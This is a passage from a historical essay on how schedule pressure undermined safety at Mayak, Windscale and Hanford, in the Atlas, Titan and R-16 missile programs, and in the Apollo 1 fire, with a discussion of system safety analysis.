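Then the cooling failed in a tank that had no working instruments. The waste dried out and left a mixture of nitrates and acetates, in effect an oxidizer and a fuel. The mixture heated to about 350°C and exploded at 4:20 p.m. on 29 September 1957, with the force of 70 to 100 tons of TNT.

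The blast released about 740,000 TBq of radioactivity. Nine-tenths fell close by, and the rest drifted over 217 towns and villages with 270,000 inhabitants. Soldiers moved about 1,100 people from the three worst-hit villages, but only after seven to ten days. The next evacuations began about eight months later, after people had spent months eating contaminated food. In the end about 10,000 people had to leave. Moving more villages would have cost too much, according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *The Kyshtym Explosion*, so officials had monitors buy and destroy the most contaminated produce instead.

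Doctors found no extra cancers among 1,059 people from the three worst villages, but the group was too small and the follow-up too short for a firm conclusion. Nobody had set up a health registry for the whole area by 1990. Standring and colleagues give a combined dose of 5,800 person-sieverts, the sum of the individual doses of everyone affected. Cochran and colleagues assume one cancer death for every 10 person-sieverts, which would mean about 580 deaths from that dose. More recent risk factors would roughly halve that estimate.

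*Risk of mortality from diseases of the circulatory system* puts the average total dose for workers at the main plants at 0.43 gray, or roughly 430 mSv. At that dose, the same rule gives about 960 deaths among them. Brown calls Mayak a catastrophe "more deadly than a Hiroshima-style attack", which implies a toll in the tens of thousands. That is hard to reconcile with these doses, even allowing for inhaled plutonium and the Techa villages.

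### Windscale's air-cooled reactors

British engineers at first wanted to cool their reactors with water, as at Hanford. That design needed a remote site with a great deal of very pure water, and the only suitable one they could find was in the Scottish Highlands, where building might have delayed the project by two years. They also worried that a reactor could run out of control in seconds if it lost its water. So they built two air-cooled reactors, called piles, at Windscale on the northwest coast of England.

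Air cooling was therefore faster to build and in one respect safer. Each pile was a block of graphite with horizontal channels for foot-long cartridges of uranium sealed in aluminum. Fans blew air past the cartridges, which had fins to help shed heat, and out through a 120-meter chimney. Workers unloaded a channel by pushing new cartridges in at the front until the old ones fell out of the back into water. But hot uranium burns in air, and the airflow could carry anything that escaped from a broken cartridge directly outside.

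At a meeting during construction, the physicist Terence Price argued that if a cartridge split open and caught fire, radioactive dust would go straight up the chimney, so the chimneys needed filters. The others thought the problem too difficult and left it out of the minutes. Sir John Cockcroft, the head of Britain's atomic research establishment, was alarmed enough to order the filters anyway. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1* (2025), he was concerned about a fire at the rear of the reactor. The builders had already started on the chimneys, so they had to winch the filters to the top. Many on the project resented the cost and delay and called the filters "Cockcroft's Folly".

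The graphite was also a hazard because it stored energy. Neutrons knock carbon atoms out of place in the crystal, and each displaced atom holds a little energy. If the graphite warms enough, the atoms return to their places and release that energy as heat, which can trigger the same change nearby. The British knew little about this effect until one of the piles grew unexpectedly hot. From then on, operators released the energy deliberately through a procedure called annealing. They reduced the airflow, used the chain reaction to warm the graphite and let the released heat spread through the block. Over the years, the stored energy became harder to release.

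### How the hydrogen bomb used up the margins

In the mid-1950s Britain committed to building a hydrogen bomb on a tight schedule, which got tighter when the United States and the Soviet Union began discussing a test ban that might take effect in 1958. The weapon needed tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen. There was no time to build a reactor to make it, so managers put cartridges of lithium and magnesium into Pile 1, where neutrons turned the lithium into tritium. They also added enriched uranium. Staff warned that lithium and magnesium burn easily, but managers overruled them.

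The first British hydrogen bomb test, in May 1957, fell short of its goal, and the revised design needed about five times as much tritium. To raise production, engineers trimmed the cartridges' aluminum cooling fins, as they had done earlier to make more plutonium. Aluminum absorbs some neutrons, so smaller fins left more neutrons for production, but they also let the cartridges run hotter. They also enlarged the inside of each cartridge, which made room for more material but left less protection around it. Managers dismissed further warnings. When the first batch caused no trouble, they took that as evidence that the heat was not a problem and began full production.

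The changes moved the hottest places in the pile, but the thermometers stayed in their original positions. Operators could no longer be sure they were measuring the highest temperature.

Managers also waited longer between anneals, because each one stopped production for days. They first annealed after about 20,000 megawatt-days of operation (a megawatt-day is one megawatt of heat for a day), then extended the interval to 30,000, and to about 40,000 before the anneal of October 1957. By then the pile had more stored energy, more flammable contents and thinner protection than its designers had planned for.

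### The fire, hour by hour

Operators shut down Pile 1 shortly after 1 a.m. on Monday 7 October 1957 to prepare for the anneal. That evening they restarted the chain reaction at low power to warm the graphite. They had a short memo on the procedure but no operating manual.

Early on Tuesday the graphite seemed to be releasing its stored energy, so the operators stopped the chain reaction. By about 9 a.m. many temperatures appeared to be falling. The physicist in charge concluded that the release was dying out and ordered a second heating, which began around 11 a.m. Investigators later decided that this heating had come too soon and too fast and had probably burst a uranium cartridge. Others have since suspected that a lithium-magnesium cartridge burst instead.

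On Wednesday the temperatures rose, as is normal during an anneal. By 10 p.m. one channel had passed 400°C, and the operators let in air several times during the night to cool it.

Shortly before 6 a.m. on Thursday, instruments in the chimney detected radioactivity. The level rose again in the early afternoon, and the staff assumed that a cartridge had burst, which had happened before. They turned on the fans to cool the pile, which fed a fire they did not know about. The scanner that should have located the burst cartridge had jammed. At about 4:30 p.m. two men in protective clothing took out a plug at the front of the pile and saw four channels of fuel glowing red.

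That evening, crews pushed fuel out of the channels around the fire to make a firebreak. They also rammed the burning cartridges with scaffolding poles, but the cartridges had swollen and were stuck. In the early hours of Friday they pumped in carbon dioxide, which had no effect.

The only option left was water, which could produce hydrogen on very hot metal and cause an explosion that might break open the building. Tom Tuohy, the deputy general manager, who had been climbing to the top of the reactor to look down at the flames, supervised the attempt. Just before 9 a.m. the crews turned on the hoses. There was no explosion, but the fire kept burning. Soon after 10 a.m. Tuohy had the air supply shut off, and the flames began to die. The crews kept the water running until Saturday afternoon, when the pile was cold.

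### What escaped, and what the filters caught

The filters caught about 95 percent of the radioactive dust, by the usual estimate. They caught a smaller share of the iodine-131, the most worrying substance in the release, because the fire turned part of it into vapor, as *Airborne Radioiodine* explains. The 95 percent figure therefore does not cover all the radioactivity, and nobody can directly measure what an unfiltered chimney would have released. Still, the filters kept a great deal of longer-lived material off the farmland of northern England.

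About 1,800 TBq of iodine-131 escaped, according to the reassessment used in *Thyroid cancer incidence in cohorts exposed in childhood to 131I* (McNally, Wakeford and colleagues, 2024). Iodine settles on grass, passes into the milk of cows that graze there, and collects in the thyroid glands of children who drink the milk. Within days the authorities banned milk from the worst area. They later extended the ban to about 500 square kilometers, and farmers and dairies poured some three million liters down drains. Nobody had to leave home. The highest thyroid dose that monitors measured in a child was 160 milligrays (a measure of the energy an organ absorbs), below the 200 milligrays that the ban was meant to prevent. But monitors checked only 29 children, and later estimates for unmeasured children go as high as 360 milligrays.

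One projection gives about 60 thyroid cancers across Europe, including eight in the affected parts of Cumbria, the county around Windscale. Using a later risk factor would raise both figures by a third. An often-cited estimate for all cancers is about 190 cases, roughly 100 of them fatal.

McNally and colleagues looked for the thyroid cancers among people born in Cumbria between 1950 and 1958. They found no cases between 1981 and 2020 among the 643 born in the most contaminated area, but the rate in the rest of the county would predict only one. Adding the area of intermediate contamination gives five cases among 4,709 people, where about seven were expected. The statistical uncertainty allows for about four extra cases, and the researchers could not count any that appeared before 1981. The result makes a large local epidemic very unlikely but is compatible with the projections.

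### Two investigations

The Atomic Energy Authority, which ran Windscale, appointed an inquiry on 15 October with the approval of the prime minister, Harold Macmillan. Sir William Penney, who had led the development of the British bomb, chaired the inquiry. The other members Macmillan listed in Parliament were the deputy director of the Authority's own research establishment and two professors from the Authority's panel of engineering consultants. Hansard (1957), the parliamentary record, shows that a member of Parliament asked for an independent committee instead.

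The inquiry was quick and, despite its membership, technically serious. The committee interviewed 37 people and examined 73 exhibits between 17 and 25 October, according to the bibliographic record of the *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*. The Authority had the report by 28 October. On 8 November Macmillan told Parliament that the government was publishing "a less technical version", according to Hansard. He withheld the full report, partly because he feared it would damage nuclear cooperation with the United States, and it remained secret until 1988.

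Soviet officials investigated the tank explosion in secret, and the government released no details until 1989. The exiled biologist Zhores Medvedev described the accident in a British magazine in 1976. He worked out its location from the plants and animals mentioned in Soviet papers on radioactive contamination.

### The comparison with Hanford

Hanford had no reactor fire or tank explosion on this scale, and its workers received far smaller doses than Mayak's. Part of the reason was spare capacity, such as the extra fuel channels in the first reactor. Engineers designed the plutonium extraction plant before anyone had measured how much plutonium could safely collect in one place, but they gave it enough spare capacity for operators to work cautiously until they had the measurements, according to a history reprinted by Schlesser (1992) in *Nuclear Criticality Safety*. Mayak's waste plant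 had no such spare capacity when its cooling water became contaminated.

Hanford's neighbors fared worse than its workers. In the 1990s, the federal Hanford Environmental Dose Reconstruction Project estimated that the site had released roughly 27,000 TBq of iodine-131, about 15 times as much as the Windscale fire. Most of it escaped in the first few years, when operators hurrying to produce plutonium for bombs dissolved fuel soon after taking it out of the reactor. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so waiting a few more weeks would have eliminated most of it. The public did not learn the scale of these releases until 1986.

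Secrecy makes the three plants hard to compare, since each government hid harm and some of the figures came out only decades later. The countries also had different resources, as the United States could pay for spare capacity and rival methods, Britain could afford only one route to the bomb, and the Soviet Union was recovering from an invasion and short of uranium. The political systems mattered too. British officials stopped the sale of milk within days, while Soviet villagers ate a contaminated harvest and had no newspaper or member of parliament to ask questions for them. But all three governments withheld information from people who lived near their plants.

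Three plants are too few to separate these influences from the effect of haste. Mayak's record offers a partial test, because its average worker dose in 1960 was a sixth of its 1951 level, under the same political system and much the same secrecy. The urgency had eased after the first bombs, but the plant had also gained money, equipment and experience, so the drop cannot be credited to a slower pace alone.

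## The first American and Soviet long-range missiles, 1954–1965

In the early 1950s, only bombers could deliver the bombs made with plutonium from Hanford and Mayak. An intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM, would arrive within about thirty minutes, and no defense of the time could stop it. In March 1953, Bernard Schriever, an Air Force planner, learned that American hydrogen bomb tests had succeeded. Within days he visited the mathematician John von Neumann, who predicted that warheads would soon be light enough for a missile to carry.

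The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in 1949, and von Neumann and his colleagues wanted a response on the scale of the Manhattan Project. In February 1954 a committee he chaired urged the Air Force to develop ICBMs as fast as technology would allow. The Air Force made the Atlas missile its top research priority in May. In August it put Schriever in charge of a new organization, which began work in a vacant church near Los Angeles airport.

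### Why the Air Force stopped testing first

Between the world wars, the Army bought aircraft by a slow method called "fly before you buy". A manufacturer built a prototype, the Army tested it, and the manufacturer fixed the faults and built a second prototype for another round of tests. The factory started production only after that second round. *The Secret of Apollo*, Johnson's history of how managers ran missile and space programs, explains why this method could not work for missiles. A prototype aircraft can make hundreds of test flights, but every missile test uses up a missile, so the Air Force needed a production line just to run the tests.

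Some overlap between testing and production was therefore unavoidable, and the rest resulted from the hurry. Contractors designed the engines, guidance system, launch sites and crew training at the same time, and each had to be ready by a fixed date. Schriever called this concurrency, and Trevor Gardner, a senior civilian in the Air Force, justified it by saying, "We have to buy time with money." The Manhattan Project had worked the same way, but Schriever needed a name for the method because Congress was asking why the Air Force was using wartime methods in peacetime.

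### How Schriever's organization worked

Schriever hired a new company, Ramo-Wooldridge, to direct the engineering because he doubted that either the Air Force or Convair, the manufacturer of Atlas, had the skills. Ramo-Wooldridge's first big contribution was a blunter nose cone that weighed half as much as the old design. This cut the missile's planned weight from 460,000 to 240,000 pounds and the number of engines from five to three. Schriever also started a second ICBM, Titan, in case Atlas failed, and often hired two companies to develop the same component. He later used the same methods for Thor, a shorter-range missile.

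The Air Force's procedures were a bigger obstacle than the engineering. In 1955 Schriever showed Gardner that building test facilities for the missiles required 38 approvals. The two men set up a study group, and Schriever later admitted that he had packed it with people who would reach "the right answers". From November 1955, a single Defense Department committee approved one plan a year. By 1958 managers had cut the lead time for industrial facilities from 251 days to 43.

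Some of the discarded procedures had been useful because, as Johnson points out, they kept engineers, accountants, lawyers and the future operators of the weapon informed about each other's work. Ramo-Wooldridge's engineers often settled design changes in conversation, without recording them in any contract. In June 1956 a committee investigating the resulting cost overruns found almost everyone "more interested in getting his work done fast than in observing regulations". Besides making accounting harder, an unrecorded change can be dangerous if the people building the adjoining part never hear of it.

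### Time saved and missiles lost

The usual evidence that concurrency saved time is that Atlas was ready sooner than forecast. Von Neumann's committee had expected an operational ICBM six to eight years after design work began, and the first Atlas squadron was ready in a little over five. Butz makes this comparison in *The USAF Missile Program, A Triumph of Orderly Engineering*, a 1964 article for a magazine devoted to the Air Force.

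The program probably did save roughly one to three years, but not all of that came from concurrency. Convair had been working on Atlas since 1946, and the engines were taken almost finished from an earlier missile program. The lighter nose cone also made the job easier than the committee had assumed.

The early missiles were unreliable. Atlas often failed in its first flight tests, and about six months before it was due to enter service, five in a row failed. According to Butz, more than 60 percent of all ICBM test firings had succeeded by 1964, which means up to two in five had failed.

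The losses continued after the missiles entered service. The safety engineer Leveson (2003) reports in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* that four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos during tests within 18 months of becoming operational. That is about one explosion for every 27 years that a missile spent on duty. At that rate, the Air Force would have lost about a third of the fleet in ten years.

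### Faults between the parts

Many of these failures came from interfaces, the boundaries where two parts meet or where a machine meets its operator. A missile with 10 parts has 45 possible pairs, and one with 100 parts has 4,950. Most pairs never affect each other, but somebody has to find out which ones do. On Atlas and Titan, each designer and manager was responsible for the reliability of a particular component (Leveson, *An Introduction to System Safety*), so nobody was responsible for how the components affected each other.

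Concurrency made this harder because the parts on both sides of a boundary were still changing. In Butz's example, a fuel pump that vibrates more than its specification allows could force engineers to redesign the engine, the missile's structure and even the warhead.

The faults were often simple. An Air Force safety handbook, which Leveson quotes, attributes launch failures to gyroscopes and electrical plugs that technicians had installed backward. It also describes the destruction of a silo whose elevator used counterweights to help lift a fueled missile to the surface for launch. The designers had not considered that the crew would have to lower the fueled missile after a practice countdown. On the first attempt, the drive held until the last five feet, and then the missile fell. The explosion widened the 40-foot silo to about 100 feet.

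Other accidents had more to do with who had the authority to stop work. At another silo, managers continued a test after oxygen had built up to a dangerous level and the safety engineer had advised against going on. The resulting fire destroyed a missile. The handbook also attributes launch failures to managers who went ahead despite warning signs because they were behind schedule. In a separate accident, a single hydraulic fault dropped a 120-ton door and killed five people.

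According to Leveson, investigators found so many weaknesses that the Air Force retired the whole weapon system rather than pay to fix them, and brought in its successor, Minuteman, sooner. Safety was probably not the only reason. The Air Force Historical Foundation (2025) notes that Minuteman, which burned solid fuel, could launch almost instantly and cost much less to maintain.

### Analyzing a hazard before the accident

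The Air Force had always learned from crashes by investigating each one, fixing the cause and flying again, a method engineers called "fly-fix-fly". Between 1952 and 1966 it lost 7,715 aircraft and blamed most of the accidents on pilots. ICBMs had no pilots, so their accidents could not be explained that way. A rocket engine can also explode within half a second of becoming unstable, too fast for anyone to react, and with a nuclear weapon even one accident might be too many.

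The alternative was system safety, which means looking for hazards in the whole system before anyone uses it. The silo elevator shows how this works.

The analysts begin with the loss they want to prevent, an explosion in the silo, and the hazard that could lead to it, a fueled missile moving out of control. Then they list everything the elevator must do: raise an empty missile for maintenance, raise a fueled one for launch, hold it at the surface, and lower it again if the launch is canceled. This list alone would probably have exposed the fault, because someone would have had to ask whether the drive could control a fueled missile on the way down.

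Next, they work backward from the hazard to its possible causes and draw the result as a diagram called a fault tree. Suppose the elevator has a drive and an emergency brake. The missile falls only if the drive slips and the brake fails to catch it. If each fails on one descent in 100, and the two failures are independent, both fail together on one descent in 10,000. But if a fueled missile is too heavy for both the drive and the brake, the brake will fail whenever the drive does, and the missile will fall on one descent in 100. The diagram helps analysts notice such shared causes even when they have no reliable numbers, which is normal early in a design.

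Finally, the analysts choose a remedy, preferably one that removes the hazard. The crew might drain the missile at the surface before lowering it. If that is impractical, the designers could build a stronger drive and a brake that can hold the full weight. Clearing people out of the silo is the weakest remedy, because it limits the harm without preventing the explosion. The analysts record their decision and repeat the analysis whenever the design changes.

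Testing the elevator's parts separately might never have revealed the problem, since each could have met its specification. Leveson therefore distinguishes safety from reliability. Her rule of thumb is that engineers make 70 to 90 percent of safety-related decisions early in a design, when changing a drawing is still cheap.

### Minuteman and the military standard

The Air Force's missile division published its first system safety specification in 1962, and Minuteman became the first weapon whose contracts required a formal safety program. Engineers developed fault trees largely to cope with Minuteman's complexity. The Atlas F squadrons became operational only in late 1962, so earlier failures must have prompted the specification. The silo explosions then strengthened the case for it.

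Other parts of the missile organization became more formal too. Inspectors watched and recorded each step of manufacturing. Their separate reporting channels protected them from pressure by contractors and officials. By the early 1960s engineers were writing documents that defined each interface, so that a change on one side had to reach the people on the other. Air Force Lieutenant Colonel Benjamin Bellis concluded in 1962 that concurrency "requires MORE formality, not LESS".

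In 1966 the Defense Department required a system safety program in every contract to develop or modify a weapon. Its standard for these programs, MIL-STD-882, followed in June 1969. The department dropped it in 1994 along with its other military standards, then brought it back a few years later in what Leveson calls a watered-down form.

It is hard to say how many accidents system safety prevented, because Minuteman also used solid fuel, which removed the need to pump volatile liquids into a missile shortly before launch. A lower accident rate would therefore not prove that the analysis worked. System safety gave managers better information about hazards, but it did not give safety engineers the authority to stop a test, and this limit mattered when a program was rushed.

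### The Titan II fire near Searcy

Builders began work on a Titan II silo near Searcy, Arkansas, in January 1961, before the first system safety specification existed. There were 55 civilian workers inside it on 9 August 1965, painting, flushing hydraulic lines and strengthening the site against a Soviet attack. The Air Force had removed the warhead from the missile beside them but left the fuel and oxidizer on board.

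At about 1 p.m. a fire broke out, smoke filled the silo and the lights failed. Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Titan II Missile Accident (1965)* records that 53 of the 55 workers died, 52 from suffocation and one by drowning in hydraulic fluid. Most of the men near 17-year-old Gary Lay rushed for the emergency ladder, but Lay ran through the flames to the control center tunnel and survived. The other survivor knew that route from working at similar sites. US Deadly Events' *Titan II ICBM silo fire leading to workmen suffocation* quotes a fire protection association's summary, which describes a few men jamming a narrow passage as they tried to reach the ladder.

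The Air Force concluded that a welder had accidentally hit a hydraulic line and that the spray had caught fire. Lay testified that nobody was welding on his level that day and told the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2015) that he believed an electrical short had started the fire. The investigators also found that so many people died because the silo had poor ventilation and no alternative exits, and because the elevator had no power supply of its own.

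The accident could have been worse. The power failure shut off the air conditioning, and the missile's oxidizer boils at about 70°F. The silo reached 80°F that night before it began to cool.

This was one fire among 54 Titan II launch sites, so it doesn't show that all of them were about to burn. Lay remembered a sign at the site that read "206 days without an accident", according to ARGenWeb's *Silo Fire Casualty List*. The sign was probably accurate, but a count of ordinary injuries could not measure the risk of a rare fire in a silo with one way out. The fire also can't be blamed simply on concurrency, because the silo had been in service for more than two years and the Air Force had chosen to leave the missile fueled while dozens of people worked around it.

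### The R-16 explosion

Soviet commanders had made a similar choice five years earlier, with a much less reliable rocket. The Soviet Union's first ICBM took too long to prepare for launch because it used liquid oxygen, which boils away. Its replacement, the R-16, burned liquids that could stay in the tanks longer, but they were poisonous and highly corrosive, and they ignited on contact with each other.

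The first launch of the Soviet R-16 missile was originally planned for July 1961, according to the rocket designer Boris Chertok, cited in Smithsonian magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster* (2010). Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, wanted it to fly before 7 November 1960, the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution. The missile's chief designer, Mikhail Yangel, was eager to impress the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and sent the first R-16 to the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan with many problems unsolved.

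RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster* reconstructs what happened next from documents and eyewitness accounts. Crews fueled the rocket on 23 October and found a leak of more than 140 drops a minute, which managers accepted. That evening a faulty control panel burst the wrong set of membranes, which kept the propellants out of the engine lines. The corrosive propellants could now stay in the rocket for no more than two days.

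The range's commander later said that his team had proposed draining the rocket, but the launch managers refused. They had no procedure for draining it, and the propellants would have left it unfit for another attempt. In some accounts, Nedelin shouted that a nuclear war would allow no time for such things. Instead, technicians began replacing valves and an electrical distributor while the rocket was still fueled.

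Safety rules required nonessential people to leave the pad during fueling. Nedelin stayed, and the officers who should have enforced the rule were his subordinates. The next day he sat 15 to 20 meters from the rocket, and about 250 people were near it. He had received at least two calls from Moscow, possibly from Khrushchev, asking when the rocket would fly.

Crews were now running tests and launch preparations at the same time. After one test they left the command-sequence switch in its post-launch position. Other crews then connected the rocket's batteries and opened the membranes in the second stage, which left a single valve between its propellants and the engine. When someone turned the switch back to zero, it passed through the setting that opened the valve. At 6:45 p.m., half an hour before the planned launch, the second-stage engine fired into the full tank below it.

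The investigators concluded that turning the switch back before connecting the batteries would have prevented the fatal fire. Each of the two jobs made sense separately, but the fault lay in how they interacted, much as it did with the silo elevator.

The official list drawn up that week names 74 people killed, including Nedelin, and 49 injured. Sixteen of the injured died later, and searchers found two more bodies outside the pad, so RussianSpaceWeb puts the total at 92, more than a third of those near the rocket. NOVA's *Mishaps of the Space Age* gives at least 91. A Russian state commission counted 78 in 1994, and The Space Review reports estimates from 60 to 150. Yangel survived because he had gone to smoke at a safe distance.

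The government announced that Nedelin had died in a plane crash, and officials told other families to say the same. At first they would not tell the hospital what had poisoned its patients. The Soviet press did not publish the story until 1989. By contrast, NZPA-Reuter's *53 Die In Missile Silo Explosion* reported the Searcy fire to readers in New Zealand within days, along with President Lyndon Johnson's order for an investigation.

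*The Russian R-16 Nedelin Disaster* (Abiin, Maricle-Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2015) attributes the explosion mainly to poor safety management rooted in Soviet culture and politics. That explains why nobody could send a marshal away from the pad. It explains the decision to carry on less well, because American managers also continued a silo test against a safety engineer's advice and, in other cases, launched despite warning signs because of schedule pressure.

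### Whether the missile gap justified the losses

The defense of concurrency depends on what might have happened without it. Butz argues that President Eisenhower's decision to hurry prevented a period in which only the Soviet Union had ICBMs. Fear of such a period was reasonable in 1954, because the Soviet Union had built an atomic bomb and kept its missile work secret. It seemed even more reasonable in October 1957, when a Soviet rocket put Sputnik, the first satellite, into orbit.

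Johnson also points out that military officers gain money and influence when people believe in a foreign threat, so the people judging how urgently the missiles were needed had an interest in finding the need urgent. A missile that fails more than half the time is a weak deterrent even if it is deployed early, and by 1959 members of Congress were asking why such expensive missiles did not work.

Fear of a missile gap also outlasted the evidence for it. By late 1961 American intelligence had concluded that the Soviet Union had only a few ICBMs, so the gap did not exist. The Atlas F squadrons became operational about a year later. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gave commanders a new reason to keep missiles ready, but it did not justify failing to check how much weight an elevator could carry.

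The missile gap is therefore a fair defense of starting production before the tests were finished, which saved time but wrecked rockets. It does much less to justify ignoring a safety engineer or skipping an analysis that would probably have taken weeks. Nedelin gained even less by rushing. Despite the explosion, the R-16 made its first successful flight on 2 February 1961, about five months ahead of the original plan. If he had scrapped the leaking rocket and waited for the next one, he would probably have missed only the anniversary.

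## The Apollo program and the fire of 1967

Apollo, the American program to land people on the Moon, took many of its methods and some of its managers from the missile programs. Samuel Phillips, who had directed Minuteman for the Air Force, became Apollo's program director at NASA, the civilian space agency. But Apollo's rockets had to carry people, so NASA could not accept as many failures as the Air Force had with Atlas.

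In May 1961, when only one American had flown in space, for 15 minutes, President Kennedy asked Congress to support landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the decade was out. NASA treated the end of 1969 as the deadline. According to Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo*, a history of the program, George Mueller, who took charge of NASA's human spaceflight in 1963, defended the pace partly by arguing that a slower program would have to pay its workforce for longer. Apollo was spending more than $2.5 billion a year by 1965, so this was a serious argument, though it left out what an accident might cost.

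### Flying the whole rocket at once

The Saturn V, the three-stage rocket that would carry crews to the Moon, was too expensive to test through repeated launches. NASA planned to build only 15, so engineers did most of their testing on the ground. After violent pressure waves destroyed several early first-stage engines, engineers set off small bombs inside running engines and kept changing the design until the waves died out by themselves. This took about 2,000 full-scale firings. They also fired complete stages on test stands before launching them.

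Engineers normally launched a new rocket with a working first stage and dummy upper stages, then replaced the dummies one at a time on later flights. In late 1963 Mueller ordered that the first Saturn V fly with all its stages working and an Apollo spacecraft on top, an approach engineers called all-up testing.

Suppose each of the three stages has a 90 percent chance of working on its first flight. Adding one stage at a time takes at least three launches. Flying all three together has a 73 percent chance of complete success on the first launch (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and if only the third stage fails, engineers have still tested the other two. But a first-stage failure also destroys two good upper stages. Flying them together with nobody on board is a form of spending at risk. Wernher von Braun, whose team developed the Saturn V, thought the idea reckless at first but came to accept it, partly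 because a rocket with dummy stages bends and vibrates differently from the real one.

The first Saturn V flew successfully, without a crew, on 9 November 1967. The Soviet Union also used all-up testing for its Moon rocket, the N1, launching it with all its stages ready to fire, but it never built a stand to test the complete first stage and its 30 engines on the ground. All four N1 launches between 1969 and 1972 failed. All-up testing probably needs thorough ground testing to succeed.

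People tended to think of Apollo's crewed ground tests as safe. One exception was a reviewer named Ronald Newswald, according to American Spacecraft's *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport*, a history of the launch site. After reading the proceedings of a conference on space chambers, he predicted that the first spaceflight death would probably happen on the ground.

### Warnings about fire and workmanship

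Others had warned specifically about fire. In 1964 a medical researcher who surveyed the evidence for NASA reported that even supposedly flameproof materials would burn in pure oxygen, which Apollo crews were going to breathe. The same year Frank Hendel, a scientist at North American Aviation, which built the Apollo spacecraft, wrote that the danger of fire was especially great on the launch pad. Oxygen fires broke out at an Air Force base, a Navy diving unit and a contractor's plant between 1964 and 1966. In September 1966 an executive at General Electric warned Joseph Shea, NASA's manager for the spacecraft, about the risk of a fire on the ground.

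NASA also knew that North American was struggling. In late 1965 Phillips led a review of the company because of its "continual failure" to make enough progress, according to NASA's text of the findings. His team found that the spacecraft and the second stage of the Saturn V were behind schedule and had serious technical problems. It had little confidence that the company would deliver the spacecraft as promised. Phillips sent the findings to North American's president on 19 December. After a follow-up visit in April 1966, he told the president that the company was moving in the right direction.

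The Phillips review concerned management, cost, schedule and quality. It did not predict that a cabin could burn in seconds, though some people read it after the fire as a missed prediction. Better workmanship might have prevented the spark. The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968) records NASA testimony that the review's findings had nothing to do with the fire. Senators Edward Brooke and Charles Percy were less sure. They pointed out that the spacecraft that burned had been on the production line during Phillips's inspection, and that investigators later found some of the same weaknesses. NASA had also never told Congress about the review. Its administrator, James Webb, at first denied that such a report existed, apparently because he did not know about it, as NASA later noted.

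Thomas Baron, a North American quality inspector at the launch site, complained of poor workmanship, dirty work areas and improper testing. He filed so many reports that his department ran out of forms. NASA interviewed him in December 1966, and the company dismissed him the next month. Company officials later conceded that about half of his complaints were justified, but American Spacecraft concludes that none of the faults he reported was serious enough to cause a disaster.

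The most specific warning was in Apollo's own paperwork. In August 1966, as NASA prepared to accept the spacecraft, reviewers recorded that Velcro and other materials in the cabin were "unsatisfactory for flight". North American and NASA listed the undesirable materials, but the spacecraft went to Florida with them still inside. NASA's panel on the history of the spacecraft also found a half-finished report that counted about 1,300 nonmetallic materials in the cabin. Of these, 350 met North American's criteria, 300 did not, and nobody had determined the status of the other 650. The report was for a review that NASA planned to hold about two weeks before launch. That review would have been early enough to protect a crew in space, but the crew was due to sit in the cabin on the launch pad before then.

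### Oxygen, fuel and the hatch

In space, an Apollo cabin held pure oxygen at 5 pounds per square inch (psi), about a third of normal air pressure. Engineers preferred this to an oxygen-nitrogen mixture because it needed less equipment, and because a fault in the mixing controls could leave a crew without enough oxygen. On the launch pad, however, the surrounding air pressed inward at 14.7 psi, and the hull was built to hold pressure in. Technicians therefore filled the cabin with pure oxygen at 16.7 psi, as they had in the earlier Mercury and Gemini spacecraft.

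Ordinary air at sea level contains about 3.1 psi of oxygen (21 percent of 14.7), so the cabin on the launch pad had more than five times as much oxygen per cubic foot as the air outside. NASA had chosen materials partly by burning samples at 5 psi. The main fuels in the cabin burned about twice as fast at the pressure on the launch pad, according to Apollo Explorer's *The Apollo Spacecraft*, a chronology. These fuels included Velcro, foam and netting. For the test, technicians had also added paper checklists, nylon covers and two foam pads to protect equipment while the crew practiced an emergency escape.

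The Apollo cabin had an inner hatch that opened inward, with two more layers outside it. NASA had considered a quick-opening hatch like those on earlier spacecraft but feared that it might open by accident in space. In 1961, the hatch on the astronaut Virgil Grissom's Mercury capsule had blown off after landing, and the capsule sank in the Atlantic. Cabin pressure helped keep Apollo's inner hatch closed. At 2 psi above the outside air, it pushed on each square foot of the hatch with 288 pounds of force. Even after releasing this pressure, a crew needed at least a minute to escape.

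### The test of 27 January 1967

The "plugs-out" test was a launch rehearsal in which the spacecraft would switch to its own power and technicians would disconnect its cables. The rocket beneath it had no fuel. Grissom entered the cabin at 1 p.m., followed by Roger Chaffee and Edward White. Technicians installed the hatch and began filling the cabin with oxygen at about 2:45. Radio trouble then held up the countdown, and at 6:20 the crew was waiting with ten minutes left.

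At 6:30:55 instruments recorded a brief power failure. Ten seconds later the crew reported a fire. NASA's *Report of Apollo 204 Review Board to the Administrator* (1967) concludes that an electrical arc near the floor on the left side of the cabin was the most probable cause, but investigators never identified the exact source.

White seems to have reached for the hatch, as the emergency procedure required. But the fire was already heating the gas and raising the pressure, and the crew could not open the hatch against it. The cabin burst 14.7 seconds after the first report, when the pressure had reached at least 29 psi and was pushing on the hatch with about a ton of force per square foot. The rupture released the pressure, but the cabin filled with carbon monoxide and other toxic gases, and all three men soon lost consciousness and died.

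Flames from the rupture drove back the workers outside. Several returned, wearing gas masks designed for fuel vapors, and struggled with the hatches in thick smoke. They needed about five minutes to open all three layers, and by then doctors could not have revived the crew. The first firefighters arrived about nine minutes after the alarm, and the first doctors about twelve. Doctors treated 27 men for smoke inhalation.

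### A rule that depended on a label

NASA already required safety staff to review test procedures and emergency teams to be ready, but only for tests classified as hazardous. It routinely classified tests that way if they involved fuel, supercold liquids, high-pressure tanks, live explosives or an altitude chamber (a sealed room that imitates the thin air of high altitude). The plugs-out test involved none of these, so it went ahead under ordinary procedures.

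NASA's panel on test procedures found that the Kennedy Space Center's safety office had never received the plan for the test. Reviewers had classified an earlier version, written for a spacecraft that flew without a crew, as nonhazardous. The safety office would receive a later version only if a change made the test hazardous. Planners made such a change on 31 October 1966, when they decided to run the test with a crew, a closed hatch and pure oxygen, but none of them recognized the danger in the almost three months before the test.

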